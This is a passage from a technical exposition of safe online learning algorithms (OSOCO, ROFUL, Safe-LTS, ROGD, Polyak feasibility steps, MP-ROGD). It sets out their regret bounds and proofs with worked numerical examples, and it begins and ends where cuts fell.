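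To bound the second part, take a single constraint a·x ≤ b and write w for the uncertainty at the target, β·‖x̃‖_V. The target is in the optimistic set, so â·x̃ − w ≤ b, and therefore â·x̃ + w ≤ b + 2w. Scaling the target by a factor α scales both the estimate and its uncertainty by α. The upper estimate at α·x̃ is then at most α(b + 2w), which equals b when α = b/(b + 2w). Hence

γ ≥ b/(b + 2w), and after rearranging, 1 − γ ≤ 2γw/b.

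Here γw equals β·‖x_t‖_V, the uncertainty at the action the learner plays. So the learner scales its target down a lot only when it is about to take an informative reading, and that reading reduces the uncertainty in the target's direction. If it moved to the nearest certified point instead, it might take its reading in a different direction and leave the uncertainty at the target unchanged.

By the standard elliptic potential lemma, the squares of ‖x_t‖_V over T rounds add up to at most 2d·log(1 + T/(λd)), whatever actions the learner plays. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the unsquared terms then add up to at most √(2dT·log(1 + T/(λd))). The √T is easiest to see in one dimension, where a learner that plays close to 1 has an uncertainty proportional to 1/√t in round t, and the sum of 1/√t over T rounds is about 2√T. OSOCO uses slightly outdated sets within a phase, but the determinant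 at most doubles in that time, so the bound grows by at most another factor of two.

The table compares the regret of two strategies for a learner that knows the loss is −x, keeps a safety margin of two standard errors and always estimates the constraint exactly. In the first, the learner plays 0.5 for the number of rounds that minimizes its regret and then stops learning. In the second, it always plays the largest action it has certified as safe so far.

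| Rounds | Regret, exploring first | Regret, updating in every round |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 76 | about 13 |
| 1,000,000 | about 8,100 | about 400 |

Updating only when V_t doubles, as OSOCO does, raises the figures in the last column by about a fifth.

The full theorem allows an adversary to choose convex loss functions whose gradients have length at most G. Take T ≥ 3 and λ = max(1, D²), and let b_min be the smallest of the limits. Then, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, every action is safe and

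Regret ≤ 4(DG/b_min)·β_T·√(3dT·log T) + C·√(4dT·log T) + 2DG·√(2T·log(1/δ)).

The constant C comes from the base algorithm, whose regret must be at most C√T on any bounded set of actions. With a good choice of base algorithm, the whole bound is of order d√T, up to logarithmic factors. Hutchinson and colleagues present this as an improvement on the best earlier rate, T^(2/3), under the same assumptions. But their learner observes the whole loss function, while SO-PGD needs only a gradient. This difference disappears for linear losses, because the gradient determines a linear function up to a constant.

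The bound's growth rate is much more useful than its numerical value. In the running example with T = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the first term alone is about 19,000, but no safe learner can have a regret above 1,000, because even the worst safe action adds only 1 to the regret per round.

The bound depends on the margin through b_min, because b is the slack at the action 0, towards which the learner scales. If the uncertainty w at the target is 0.05, a margin of 1 guarantees that the learner can keep 91% of its target, while a margin of 0.1 guarantees only half. A small margin is most harmful in several dimensions, because scaling shrinks every coordinate of the action, so one tight limit can force the learner to halve quantities unrelated to it. In one dimension the harm is smaller, because a tight limit also means that the best safe action is close to 0 and there is less to lose. As the margin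 goes to zero, so does the fraction of the target that the bound guarantees, and that case needs other methods.

### The optimistic set is not convex

Most fast online algorithms need the set of permitted actions to be convex, meaning that it contains the line segment between any two of its points. The pessimistic set is convex, but the optimistic set usually isn't. Suppose the constraint could be either 2x₁ ≤ 1 or 2x₂ ≤ 1. The action (0, 2) is safe under the first candidate and (2, 0) is safe under the second, so both are in the optimistic set. Their midpoint (1, 1) is safe under neither candidate, so it is outside the set, and the set isn't convex.

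The base algorithm therefore has to work on non-convex sets, which requires randomising. One option is Hedge, which keeps a weight on each of many fixed actions, lowers the weights of those with high losses, and picks an action with probability proportional to its weight. Hedge over a fine grid gives the d√T bound, but the number of grid points grows exponentially with the dimension. For five coordinates, D = 4, G = 1 and a block of 1,000 rounds, Hutchinson and colleagues' proof bounds this number by about 6 × 10¹³.

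The more efficient version enlarges the optimistic set a little to split it into 2d convex pieces. The uncertainty ‖x‖_V is the ordinary length of the vector z = V^(−1/2)·x. The efficient version replaces this length with √d times the largest absolute value of any coordinate of z, which is never smaller. For each choice of a coordinate and a sign, the condition on x becomes linear, which gives the 2d pieces. The learner runs gradient descent separately on each piece and uses Hedge only to choose among them, so it needs 2d projections per round instead of a huge grid.

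The extra room makes the targets more optimistic than necessary. The uncertainty in the optimistic set and the bound on the scaling loss can both be up to √d times as large as before, which raises the rate from d√T to d^(3/2)√T. The extra √d comes entirely from safety. Choosing among 2d pieces adds only a term in log d to the constant C, so the base algorithm's part of the bound grows more slowly with d than it did with the grid. With 100 coordinates, the worst-case bound is about ten times larger, but each round takes 200 projections, which is feasible, unlike the grid.

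### Safety in expectation, and random constraints

With different settings, the same algorithm keeps the expected constraint value within the limit in every round. The learner uses the slightly stricter limit b − b_min/T and chooses δ small enough that the gap offsets, in expectation, any violations in the rare runs where the confidence bound fails. In the running example with 1,000 rounds, the stricter limit is 0.999 and δ = 1/16,000. The stricter limit adds at most GD, or 4, to the expected regret, and the small δ adds little because β_T depends on δ only through a logarithm.

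When the constraint is fixed, the same settings make all 1,000 actions safe with probability above 99.98%, which is stronger than safety in expectation.

Hutchinson and colleagues extend OSOCO to random constraints A_t·x ≤ b_t, where the pairs (A_t, b_t) are independent draws from one distribution and the learner sees only the constraint value at its action. They treat the average constraint as the fixed one and each round's deviation from it as noise. This noise depends on the action, but its mean is still zero, so the estimate works as before. The learner must know the average constraint value at 0, which must be strictly negative. If the constraints are also bounded, the expected constraint value is at most zero in every round. The expected regret against the best action that is safe on average is of order d√T, or d^(3/2)√T for the efficient version.

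Suppose a in the running example is 0.8 or 1.2 with equal probability in each round. The average is 1, so an action of 0.96 has an average constraint value of −0.04. In about half the rounds, however, a is 1.2 and the value is 0.96 × 1.2 − 1 ≈ 0.15, which violates the constraint. To be safe in every round, the learner would have to keep its action at or below 1/1.2 ≈ 0.83. The guarantee therefore suits a limit on average load, but not one that must hold in every round.

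Earlier algorithms for random constraints guarantee that expected regret and the expected signed total of violations are both of order √T. They handle curved constraints and don't need to be given the average constraint value at a safe action, though they typically receive the whole constraint function after each round.

### When the learner also sees the loss only at its action

OSOCO's base algorithm learns from each loss function how every target would have done. In each round of a safe linear bandit, the learner plays an action x_t and observes only a reward θ·x_t plus noise and a constraint value a·x_t plus noise, where θ and a are unknown. This problem is harder because the learner must also explore to learn the reward, but easier because θ is the same in every round, so the learner can use all its past data and never has to restart. Regret here compares average rewards, excluding the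 noise.

*Safe Linear Thompson Sampling with Side Information* (Moradipari, Amani and colleagues, 2019) adapts Thompson sampling, a classic method for bandits without safety constraints. Thompson sampling randomly perturbs the estimate of θ and plays the best action for the perturbed estimate, so it sometimes explores directions in which the estimate is uncertain. The adapted algorithm, Safe-LTS, does the same but chooses only from actions in the pessimistic set.

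The best safe action x* may lie outside that set. The usual proof requires the learner to be optimistic with some fixed probability, meaning that the action it picks looks at least as good under the perturbed estimate as x* really is. A learner confined to shorter actions needs a larger perturbation to meet this requirement. Moradipari and colleagues consider the longest certified action in the direction of x* and show, by the same kind of scaling argument as in OSOCO, that enlarging the perturbation by a factor of 1 + 2LS/b is enough. Here L is the length of the longest action and S bounds the lengths of both θ and a. For L = 2, S = 2 and b = 1, the factor is 9. The margin b is again in the denominator, and the rate in T is the same as without a safety constraint.

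*Directional Optimism for Safe Linear Bandits* (Hutchinson, Turan and Alizadeh, 2023) also has the learner scale back a target action. The best safe action always lies as far out in its direction as the constraint allows, because going further would increase the reward. The learner therefore has to choose a direction, and the constraint determines the distance. The paper's algorithm, ROFUL, finds the action in the optimistic set with the highest upper estimate of the reward and scales it back into the pessimistic set. It always allows actions of length up to b/S_a, where S_a is the known bound on the length of a, because prior knowledge already guarantees that these are safe.

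The table gives the regret bounds up to logarithms and constants. In each case the learner is safe in every round with high probability.

| Algorithm | How it chooses | Regret | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe-LTS | best certified action for a perturbed reward estimate | d^(3/2)√T/b | convex action set containing 0 |
| GenOP | best certified action for an inflated upper estimate of the reward | d√T/b | known bound S_θ on the length of θ |
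| ROFUL | most promising optimistic action, scaled back | d√T/b | action set contains the line from 0 to each of its points |
| PD-ROFUL | ROFUL until one direction stands out, then only that direction | d²/(b²Δ) + √T/b | safe actions in any other direction are worse by at least a known Δ > 0 |
| Safe-PE | plays the most uncertain actions and eliminates poor directions | √(dT)/b² | finitely many directions, far fewer than 2^d; independent noise |

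GenOP is Hutchinson and colleagues' name for a generic version of several earlier algorithms. Its inflation factor, 1 + 2S_θ/b, is fixed in advance from worst-case quantities, while ROFUL's scaling adjusts to the data. ROFUL's bound is smaller than GenOP's when S_θ − ‖θ‖ > S_a − b, which means the learner knows less about how large the rewards are than about how tight the constraint is. If we rescale the running example so that actions run from 0 to 1, then ‖θ‖ is 2, S_a is 4 and b is 1, so ROFUL has the smaller bound only if S_θ exceeds 5.

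Safe-LTS has the worst rate in the table but the easiest computation. Moradipari and colleagues explain that it only maximises a linear function over a convex set in each round, while methods based on upper estimates optimise over the action and the reward vector together. For a problem with many coordinates, the easier computation may justify the extra √d in the bound.

ROFUL picks a wrong direction only about d²/(b²Δ²) times, up to logarithms. After that the problem is one-dimensional, like the running example, so the √T/b term in PD-ROFUL's bound no longer depends on d. This term is the regret from staying a little below a limit that the learner knows only approximately.

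### When the loss is the only signal

In the setting of Amani and colleagues, the learner must keep μᵀBx ≤ c but observes only noisy losses μ·x_t. The running example fits this setting if the loss is −a·x plus noise instead of −x. Each loss is then a noisy reading of a·x with the sign reversed, and 100 plays at 0.5 again give a standard error of 0.02.

Safe-LUCB starts with random actions from the small set that is safe for every possible μ. It then estimates μ, builds the pessimistic set and plays the action in that set with the lowest plausible loss. The exploration time it needs depends on the constraint's slack at the best safe action, c − μᵀBx*.

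If the slack is positive and the learner knows its value or a positive lower bound on it, exploration of order log T is enough to bring x* into the pessimistic set permanently. After that the constraint adds no regret, and the total regret is of order √T, up to logarithmic factors. If the slack is zero or unknown, the learner explores for about T^(2/3) rounds and has a regret bound of that order. Both bounds hold with high probability when T is large enough.

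Positive slack means that something other than the unknown constraint stops the learner first. In the modified example with a = 1, the slack is zero if actions run up to 2. If they run only up to 0.8, the slack is 0.2, and three readings at 0.5 are enough to certify 0.8, assuming as before that two standard errors suffice and the estimate is correct. The learner needs 13 readings for actions up to 0.9 and nearly 1,600 for actions up to 0.99. The number grows with the inverse square of the slack, so knowing that the slack is positive but tiny helps little when there are few rounds. Amani and colleagues also suggest estimating the slack during exploration and ending exploration as soon as the estimate allows, but they don't prove a separate regret bound for this version.

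The rate is worse at zero slack because playing an action may not reduce the uncertainty about the constraint at that action. This uncertainty is β·‖Bx‖_V at an action x, while playing x reduces the uncertainty in the direction of x. If B turns every vector by 90 degrees, a learner that plays (1, 0) keeps learning about the first coordinate of μ, although the constraint at (1, 0) depends on the second. The argument behind OSOCO and ROFUL then fails, because it needs each cautious action to reduce the uncertainty that made caution necessary. Safe-LUCB compensates by exploring all directions in advance.

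When B is the identity matrix, the two directions coincide, and Moradipari and colleagues note that their proof then carries over and gives √T regret even with zero slack. For general B, Amani and colleagues left open in 2019 whether any algorithm can improve on T^(2/3). A designer who can add a sensor for the constraint value, even a noisy one, can use Safe-LTS or ROFUL to get regret of order √T whatever the slack.

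## Using exact constraint values and gradients

A learner that sees exact values and gradients has no noise to average out, so it can determine a linear constraint completely from a single round. If the constraint is curved, the slope can differ between actions, and the gradient gives it only at the action the learner played. To certify that any other action is safe, the learner has to know how fast the slope can change.

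A curved version of the running example replaces a·x ≤ 1 with x² ≤ 1, so that g(x) = x² − 1. The safe actions still run from 0 to 1, and the loss is still −x. The curvature of g (its second derivative) is 2 everywhere, but the learner knows only that it lies between 1 and 4.

### What one value and one gradient certify

A convex function lies on or above each of its tangents. A tangent can therefore prove that an action is unsafe, but never that one is safe, since the function might bend upwards just beyond the point where the learner looked. Smoothness rules this out. A function g is L-smooth if, for all actions x and y,

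g(y) ≤ g(x) + ∇g(x)·(y − x) + (L/2)‖y − x‖².

It is M-strongly convex if the same expression with M in place of L is a lower bound:

g(y) ≥ g(x) + ∇g(x)·(y − x) + (M/2)‖y − x‖².

Roughly, the curvature is at most L and at least M in every direction. In the example, L = 4, M = 1, and the learner plays 0.5 and observes a value of −0.75 and a slope of 1. The table shows the two bounding curves and the true function between them.

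| Action | Lower bound (M = 1) | True value | Upper bound (L = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.13 | −1 | −0.75 |
| 0.5 | −0.75 | −0.75 | −0.75 |
| 0.75 | −0.47 | −0.44 | −0.38 |
| 0.91 | −0.26 | −0.17 | 0.00 |
| 1 | −0.13 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1.08 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.50 |

Every action up to 0.91 is certainly safe, because the upper bound is at most zero there, and every action above 1.08 is certainly unsafe. The learner can't yet classify the actions in between.

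In several dimensions the upper bound certifies a ball. Completing the square gives its centre and radius:

centre x_t − ∇g(x_t)/L, radius √(‖∇g(x_t)‖²/L² − 2g(x_t)/L).

Replacing L with M in the same formulas gives a larger ball that contains every safe action. The parts of these two balls within the set of possible actions are exactly the pessimistic and optimistic sets of a learner that uses only its latest observation, because each bounding curve is itself a possible constraint.

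The two sets agree best near the boundary:

| Action played | Value | Slope | Pessimistic set ends at | Optimistic set ends at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| 0.5 | −0.75 | 1 | 0.91 | 1.08 |
| 0.9 | −0.19 | 1.8 | 0.995 | 1.003 |

At the boundary the constraint value is zero, but the safe ball still has radius ‖∇g(x_t)‖/L, so the learner can keep moving along the boundary or away from it. This makes smoothness much more useful than a limit on the slope alone. If the learner knew only that the slope never exceeds K, it could certify a ball of radius −g(x_t)/K, which shrinks to a point at the boundary.

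For the same reason, the learner can start without a margin. The constraint x² − x ≤ 0 also allows exactly the actions from 0 to 1, but x² − x equals zero at the starting action x = 0. Its slope there is −1, so with L = 4 the learner can certify every action up to 0.5. If both the value and the gradient were zero at the start, strong convexity would imply that the starting action is the only safe one.

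### ROGD: aim in one ball, stop in the other

Hutchinson and Alizadeh's algorithm for first-order feedback, ROGD (Restrained Online Gradient Descent), keeps a target x̃_t, which may be unsafe, alongside the action x_t that it plays. Both start at a known safe action. In each round the learner does the following:

1. Play x_t and observe the loss gradient ∇f_t(x_t), the constraint value g(x_t) and the constraint gradient ∇g(x_t).
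2. Compute the two balls, cut down to the set of possible actions.
3. Take a gradient step from the target, x̃_t − η∇f_t(x_t), and move to the nearest point of the optimistic set. This is the new target x̃_{t+1}.
4. Move from x_t towards the new target as far as the pessimistic set allows. That is, find the largest γ_t between 0 and 1 for which x_t + γ_t(x̃_{t+1} − x_t) is in the set, and play that point next.

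ROGD starts each move from its current action, whereas OSOCO shrinks its target towards the known safe action 0. Finding γ_t only requires solving a quadratic equation in one unknown.

In the curved example with T = 100 and η = 0.2, the learner starts at 0 and the target moves up by 0.2 per round. The learner certifies and plays the first four targets. At 0.8, it can certify actions only up to 0.983, so it plays 0.983, making 92% of the move to the new target of 1.0. In the next round it certifies actions up to 0.9999. Its total regret is 3.02, compared with 3.00 for gradient descent with the same step size and full knowledge of the constraint.

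Step 4 checks every move against the pessimistic set, so safety depends on L but not on the step size or the losses. If the learner uses L = 1.5 when the true curvature is 2, an observation at 0 certifies actions up to 1.15. M affects only the target, so a wrong M can't make an action unsafe. But if M is too large, the optimistic set may leave out the best action, and the regret guarantee fails.

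### The proof of the regret bound

Let D be the diameter of the set of possible actions and G a bound on the length of the loss gradients. The proof compares the actions with the targets, and the targets with the best safe action x*.

**The learner always makes at least a fraction M/L of the move.** Write y = x̃_{t+1} − x_t for the full move. The target is in the optimistic set, so

∇g(x_t)·y + (M/2)‖y‖² ≤ −g(x_t).

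Now try the fraction α = M/L. The upper bound on the constraint value at x_t + αy is

g(x_t) + α∇g(x_t)·y + α²(L/2)‖y‖² = g(x_t) + α(∇g(x_t)·y + (M/2)‖y‖²),

because αL = M. By the inequality above, this is at most (1 − α)g(x_t), which is at most zero because x_t is safe. The point x_t + αy is therefore in the pessimistic set, and γ_t ≥ M/L.

**The actions stay close to the targets.** Let e_t be the distance between x_t and x̃_t. The gradient step adds at most ηG to this distance. Moving to the nearest point of the optimistic set can't increase the distance to x_t, since that set is convex and contains x_t. The learner then covers at least a fraction M/L of what remains, so

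e_{t+1} ≤ (1 − M/L)(e_t + ηG).

The distance starts at zero, and this inequality keeps it at or below (L/M − 1)ηG in every round. When L = 4M, the distance is at most three gradient steps of length ηG.

**The targets have low regret.** The optimistic set contains x*, so moving to its nearest point doesn't increase the distance to x* either. Expanding the square gives

‖x̃_{t+1} − x*‖² ≤ ‖x̃_t − x*‖² − 2η∇f_t(x_t)·(x̃_t − x*) + η²G².

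Rearranging and summing over the rounds makes the squared distances cancel, apart from the first and the last:

Σ ∇f_t(x_t)·(x̃_t − x*) ≤ D²/(2η) + ηG²T/2.

This is the standard analysis of gradient descent, and it works here although the set changes from round to round.

**Putting these together.** The losses are convex, so the regret is at most Σ ∇f_t(x_t)·(x_t − x*). Splitting x_t − x* into x_t − x̃_t and x̃_t − x* gives

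Regret ≤ (L/M − 1)ηG²T + D²/(2η) + ηG²T/2.

With η = D/(G√T), the right-hand side is (L/M)·D·G·√T. Gradient descent with a known constraint has the same bound without the factor L/M.

The proof uses strong convexity through the fraction M/L. If M were zero, the learner would have no guaranteed minimum move, and the proof would no longer rule out the actions falling far behind the targets.

### How informative the bound is

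In the curved example, the bound is 4 × 2 × 1 × 10 = 80, and the learner's regret was 3.02. A similar gap appears in one of Hutchinson and Alizadeh's own tests. The loss is x₁ + x₂, the possible actions form the unit disc, and the constraint is 4‖x‖² + 2x₁ − 2x₂ ≤ 2. They give the learner L = 8 and M = 1 and run it for T = 100 rounds with D = 2 and G = √2.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| ROGD's bound, (L/M)·D·G·√T | about 226 |
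| The same bound with the best step size | about 110 |
| Bound for a known constraint, D·G·√T | about 28 |
| Trivial maximum, D·G·T | about 283 |
| Most that a safe learner can lose in this test | about 224 |

The last figure follows from the shape of the safe set, a disc of radius 0.79 on which the loss ranges from −1.12 to 1.12. Any learner that stays safe therefore has a regret of at most 224, so a guarantee of 226 gives no further information.

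The bound is loose partly because the step size η = D/(G√T) ignores L/M. Minimising the bound over η gives η = D/(G√((2L/M − 1)T)) and a regret of at most D·G·√((2L/M − 1)T). For L/M = 8, the factor multiplying D·G·√T is then about 3.9. This smaller step gives the best guarantee for a designer who trusts the values of L and M.

The rest comes from M. The true curvature of this constraint is 8 in every direction, so the factor of 8 is due entirely to what the learner doesn't know, not to the shape of the problem. With M = 7, the original bound would be about 32. With M = 8, the assumption would specify the constraint exactly, as Hutchinson and Alizadeh note in their paper on multi-point feedback. Better prior knowledge of the curvature can help more than a longer run, because at L/M = 8 the learner needs 64 times as many rounds to bring the bound on its average regret down to the level for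 a known constraint.

The other tests also use constraints with the same curvature in every direction. In one set of runs, Hutchinson and Alizadeh draw ten random constraints of the form a‖x − b‖² ≤ a and random linear losses, and give the learner M = 1 and L = 20. The average regret per round appears to fall towards zero as T grows to 50,000. However, the experiments don't test ROGD on a constraint that is actually eight or twenty times more curved in one direction than in another.

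They also use a simpler rule for step 4. The learner moves all the way to the target if it can certify the target, and otherwise moves exactly the fraction M/L of the way. The guarantee still holds because the proof uses only this rule, but the learner approaches the boundary more slowly. In the curved example, its regret would be about 3.6.

ROGD extends to changing constraints under restrictive conditions. The safe set must never shrink, and in round t the learner must see the value and gradient of the next round's constraint at its current action. Hutchinson and Alizadeh measure regret against the best safe action of each round. If that action moves a total distance P over T rounds, the regret is of order √(T(P + 1)), provided the learner knows P when it sets its step size. The extension could suit a limit that an operator relaxes on a published schedule, but not one that might tighten.

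### Polyak feasibility steps

Hutchinson and Alizadeh left open whether ROGD's strong convexity assumption could be relaxed. Their 2025 algorithm uses the same signal and needs neither strong convexity nor smoothness. The constraint function may have corners, so the learner can combine several constraints into one by taking their maximum. At a corner, where the function has no single gradient, the learner receives a subgradient, the slope of any plane that touches the function there and stays below it elsewhere.

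Each round has two steps:

y_t = x_t − η∇f_t(x_t);

x_{t+1} = y_t − ([g(x_t) + s_t·(y_t − x_t) + ρ]₊ / ‖s_t‖²)·s_t.

Here s_t is the subgradient at x_t, [·]₊ replaces a negative number by zero, and ρ > 0 is a small buffer. If the result lies outside a known ball of radius R that contains the safe set, the learner scales it back to the ball. The second line is a step on the constraint, with the step length that Boris Polyak proposed in 1969 for minimising functions. The learner doesn't observe the constraint at y_t, so it estimates the value there from the tangent at x_t.

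The second line moves y_t to the nearest point of the half-space where the tangent is at most −ρ. This half-space contains every action with g(x) ≤ −ρ because the tangent lies below g.

Suppose the learner in the curved example is at 0.9 with ρ = 0.05, and a gradient step takes it to 1.1. The tangent at 0.9 is −0.19 + 1.8(x − 0.9), so with the buffer the half-space ends at 0.978. The learner plays that action, which is safe. Only actions up to 0.975 satisfy the constraint with the full buffer, so the learner has used up a little of it. Without a buffer, the half-space would end at 1.006 and the learner would break the constraint.

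Nothing in this update certifies the next action, as ROGD's pessimistic set does. Safety depends entirely on the buffer being large enough for the step size. Hutchinson and Alizadeh assume that loss gradients have length at most G_f, that constraint subgradients have length at most G_g, and that subgradients have length at least σ wherever g(x) = −ε. The last assumption keeps the constraint from flattening out near the boundary. From it they derive two facts about the distance from x_t to the set of actions with g(x) ≤ −ρ:

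- A Polyak step from x_t multiplies this distance by at most q = √(1 − σ²/G_g²).
- The gradient step on the loss adds at most ηG_f.

A learner that starts in this set therefore stays within ηG_f/ξ of it, where ξ = 1 − q, so the constraint value is at most G_gG_fη/ξ − ρ. Setting η = ξε/(G_fG_g√T) and ρ = ε/√T makes this bound zero, so every action is safe.

The regret has one part from gradient descent and one from the buffer:

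Regret ≤ (G_fG_gR²/(2ξε) + G_fξε/(2G_g) + G_fε/σ)·√T.

The published proof assumes that the first action is at most R away from the best one. Two points in a ball of radius R can be 2R apart, so unless the learner starts at the centre, the first term should be four times as large, though the rate is still √T.

| | ROGD | Polyak feasibility steps |
|---|---|---|
| Shape of the constraint | smooth and strongly convex | convex, corners allowed, not flat near the boundary |
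| Constants needed for safety | L | G_f, G_g, σ, ε |
| Starting action | any safe action | constraint value at most −ε/√T |
| Is every step size safe? | yes | no |
| Work per round | nearest point in a ball cut by the set of possible actions | one formula |

The weaker shape assumptions can lead to much higher regret. In the curved example, let T = 1,000 and let the known ball run from −2 to 2. Then G_f = 1, R = 2 and G_g = 4. With ε = 0.5, σ is 1.41, and the prescribed step size is about 0.00026. A Polyak learner that starts at 0 reaches only 0.26 by the end of the game and has a regret of about 870, compared with about 8 for ROGD with its standard step size. The Polyak learner needs a game of roughly 15,000 rounds to reach the boundary. When σ is much smaller than G_g, ξ is close to σ²/(2G_g²), so halving σ roughly quadruples the main term of the bound.

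Hutchinson and Alizadeh's own experiment suggests that steps longer than their theorem allows can work. They use the losses 3‖x − v_t‖², with v_t drawn at random from the unit square, and require both coordinates of x to stay between −0.5 and 0.5. Their algorithm had no violations in 30 trials of up to 20,000 rounds. An earlier algorithm by Yu, Neely and Wei, which limits only the signed total, had lower regret but broke the constraint. The experiment sets G_f = √2, but the loss gradient, 6(x − v_t), can have a length of up to 14.5 in the unit ball. The steps were therefore about ten times longer than the theorem allows, so the results support the algorithm in this one setting but are not evidence for the theorem.

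Without a strictly safe start, the learner can halve the step size and begin anywhere in the ball. It is then safe from round 1 + (2G_g²/σ²)·log(2G_gR√T/ε) onwards, which in the curved example is round 112 out of 1,000. It can also drop the buffer and accept a violation of order 1/√T per round once the effect of the starting point has faded. With η = R/(G_f√T) and a start at the centre of the ball, its regret is then at most R·G_f·√T, as for a known constraint. (The paper prints this step size as G_f/(R√T), which doesn't give the stated regret.)

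### What noise breaks

Now suppose the values carry Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1, while the gradients stay exact. In the curved example, the true constraint value at 0.9 is −0.19. If ROGD receives −0.29 instead, it certifies actions up to 1.04, where the true constraint value is +0.08.

Adding an allowance to every reading protects the learner but invalidates the proof. With an allowance of 0.3, three standard deviations, the corrected value at 0.9 is typically about +0.11. The last line of the argument for the fraction M/L holds only if this value is at most zero. When it is positive, the learner can't certify even the action it is playing, and step 4 may have no solution. The learner could avoid this by staying below about 0.84, but that adds 0.16 to its regret in every round, so its regret grows in proportion to T.

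The algorithms for linear constraints avoid this problem by pooling all their readings, which shrinks the allowance as data accumulate. ROGD uses only the latest observation, so its error is as large in round 1,000 as in round 1. It could repeat an action and average the readings, but reducing the standard error from 0.1 to 0.01 would take 100 rounds at that action, and the √T proof assumes a new gradient step in every round.

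Polyak feasibility steps have the same problem with their buffer. For T = 1,000 and ε = 0.5, the buffer is 0.016, about a sixth of the noise. A reading that is too low moves the edge of the half-space outwards, possibly past the boundary, and one that is too high can exclude the actions that the regret proof compares against. A buffer of fixed size would cover most errors, but the G_fρ/σ that it adds to the regret bound each round would no longer shrink as T grows.

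If the known safe action has no safety margin, a better proof may not be enough to guarantee both safety and √T regret. Aggarwal considers a fixed linear constraint with exact gradients, Gaussian noise on the values and a known safe action that lies exactly on the boundary. He proves that any learner whose worst-case expected regret is of order √T must have a worst-case expected budget violation of at least order √(T log T). Such a learner cannot guarantee safety in every round, because its budget violation would then be zero. The result doesn't directly cover ROGD's setting, which excludes linear constraints, but ROGD can handle a start on the boundary when the values are exact.

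## Replacing gradients with extra measurements

ROGD needs the constraint's gradient at every action it plays, but many systems report only its value. A learner can recover the gradient almost perfectly from exact values by playing a few neighbouring actions in the same round, but with noisy values this method can take thousands of readings per gradient.

### A gradient from d + 1 values

In d dimensions, the learner plays an action x and the d points x + h·e_1, …, x + h·e_d. Here e_i is the unit vector along coordinate i, and h is a small spacing. The forward difference

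(g(x + h·e_i) − g(x))/h

estimates the slope along coordinate i. In the curved example, where g(x) = x² − 1, playing 0.5 and 0.6 gives values of −0.75 and −0.64. The estimated slope is 0.11/0.1 = 1.1, while the true slope at 0.5 is 1. The error comes from the curvature between the two points, so it shrinks with the spacing. With h = 0.01 the estimate is 1.01.

If g is convex and L-smooth, each coordinate's estimate is too high by at most Lh/2, so the gradient estimate is off by at most ½√d·L·h. In general, at least d + 1 points are needed, because even a linear function has d unknown slopes and an unknown constant.

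The neighbours must be safe too, but at x = 1, the boundary in the curved example, every point x + h is unsafe. The learner could measure at 1 − h instead, but stepping the other way doesn't always work in several dimensions. If the safe set is the unit disc and the learner is at its top point, (0, 1), a small step left or right leaves the disc. The learner therefore has to keep its main action far enough from the boundary that the neighbours are also safe.

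### MP-ROGD

Hutchinson and Alizadeh do this in MP-ROGD (Multi-Point Restrained Online Gradient Descent). The learner sees only exact values of both the loss and the constraint, and it estimates both gradients by forward differences. ROGD could start on the boundary, but MP-ROGD needs a margin: the action 0 must satisfy g(0) ≤ −b for a known b > 0, and every action within a known distance r of 0 must be safe. Each round goes as follows:

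1. Play x_t and its d neighbours, and compute the two estimated gradients.
2. Build ROGD's pessimistic and optimistic sets from the estimated constraint gradient ĝ_t, with an allowance A = ½√d·L·h·D for its error.
3. Update the target and move towards it as in ROGD.
4. Multiply the resulting point by 1 − α, which pulls it slightly towards 0. This is the next main action.

The sets in step 2 are

P_t = all x with g(x_t) + A + ĝ_t·(x − x_t) + (L/2)‖x − x_t‖² ≤ 0;

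O_t = all x with g(x_t) − A + ĝ_t·(x − x_t) + (M/2)‖x − x_t‖² ≤ 0.

The allowance A is the largest possible gradient error times D, the largest distance between two actions. The safe set therefore still contains the pessimistic set and still lies inside the optimistic set.

The table shows both sets after the learner plays 0.5 in the curved example, with L = 4 and M = 1 as before. The possible actions now run from −2 to 2, so that 0 has safe neighbours on both sides, and D = 4.

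| Spacing h | Estimated slope | Allowance A | Pessimistic set ends at | Optimistic set ends at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.45 | 1.48 |
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 0.08 | 0.88 | 1.13 |
| 0.001 | 1.001 | 0.008 | 0.91 | 1.09 |
| exact gradient | 1 | 0 | 0.91 | 1.08 |

With a spacing of 0.1, the learner can't certify even the action it is playing. The spacing has to satisfy three conditions, and MP-ROGD uses the largest h that meets them all:

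- h ≤ αr, so that the neighbours are safe. The safe set is convex and contains the ball of radius r around 0, so pulling a safe point towards 0 by a fraction α leaves a safe ball of radius αr around it.
- A ≤ αb·(L − M)/(L + M), so that the learner can still make at least a fraction M/L of each move. The pull towards 0 guarantees a constraint value of at most −αb, and the allowance must use up only part of that.
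- h ≤ 1/((½√d·L·D + G)·T), so that the estimation errors and the extra actions add at most 1 to the total regret.

Regret here averages the loss over the d + 1 actions of a round. Apart from the final 1, it has two parts. The targets have a regret of at most D²/(2η) + ½d²G²ηT, by the usual analysis of gradient descent. The main actions stay within 2(L/M − 1)dGη of the targets, which adds at most 2(L/M − 1)dG²ηT. With the best step size η, this gives

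Regret ≤ 2DG·√(d(d/4 + L/M − 1)T) + 1,

and every action is safe with certainty. When d is large compared with L/M, the bound is of order d√T.

The factor d appears because Hutchinson and Alizadeh use a loose bound, dG, on the length of the estimated loss gradient. They also assume that the losses are L-smooth, so the estimate is within ½√d·L·h of the true gradient, and their third condition makes this error less than 1/(DT). The estimated gradient therefore has length at most G + 1/(DT). Using this limit in the same proof, with η and α adjusted to match, gives a bound of about 2DG·√((L/M − ¾)T), which doesn't depend on d. For d = 10, L/M = 4, D = 2, G = 1 and T = 10,000, the published bound is about 2,970 and the sharper one is about 720. ROGD's bound with its best step size is about 530.

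So with exact values, the lack of gradients adds little regret per round but requires more actions. In this case, MP-ROGD takes 110,000 actions, while ROGD takes 10,000. If each action incurs its full loss, as when eleven production units run in parallel, the total regret over all units is eleven times the figure per round. All the actions in a round must also face the same loss function, so a learner with a single unit can't take the measurements one after another while the loss changes.

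### How much the pull towards 0 costs

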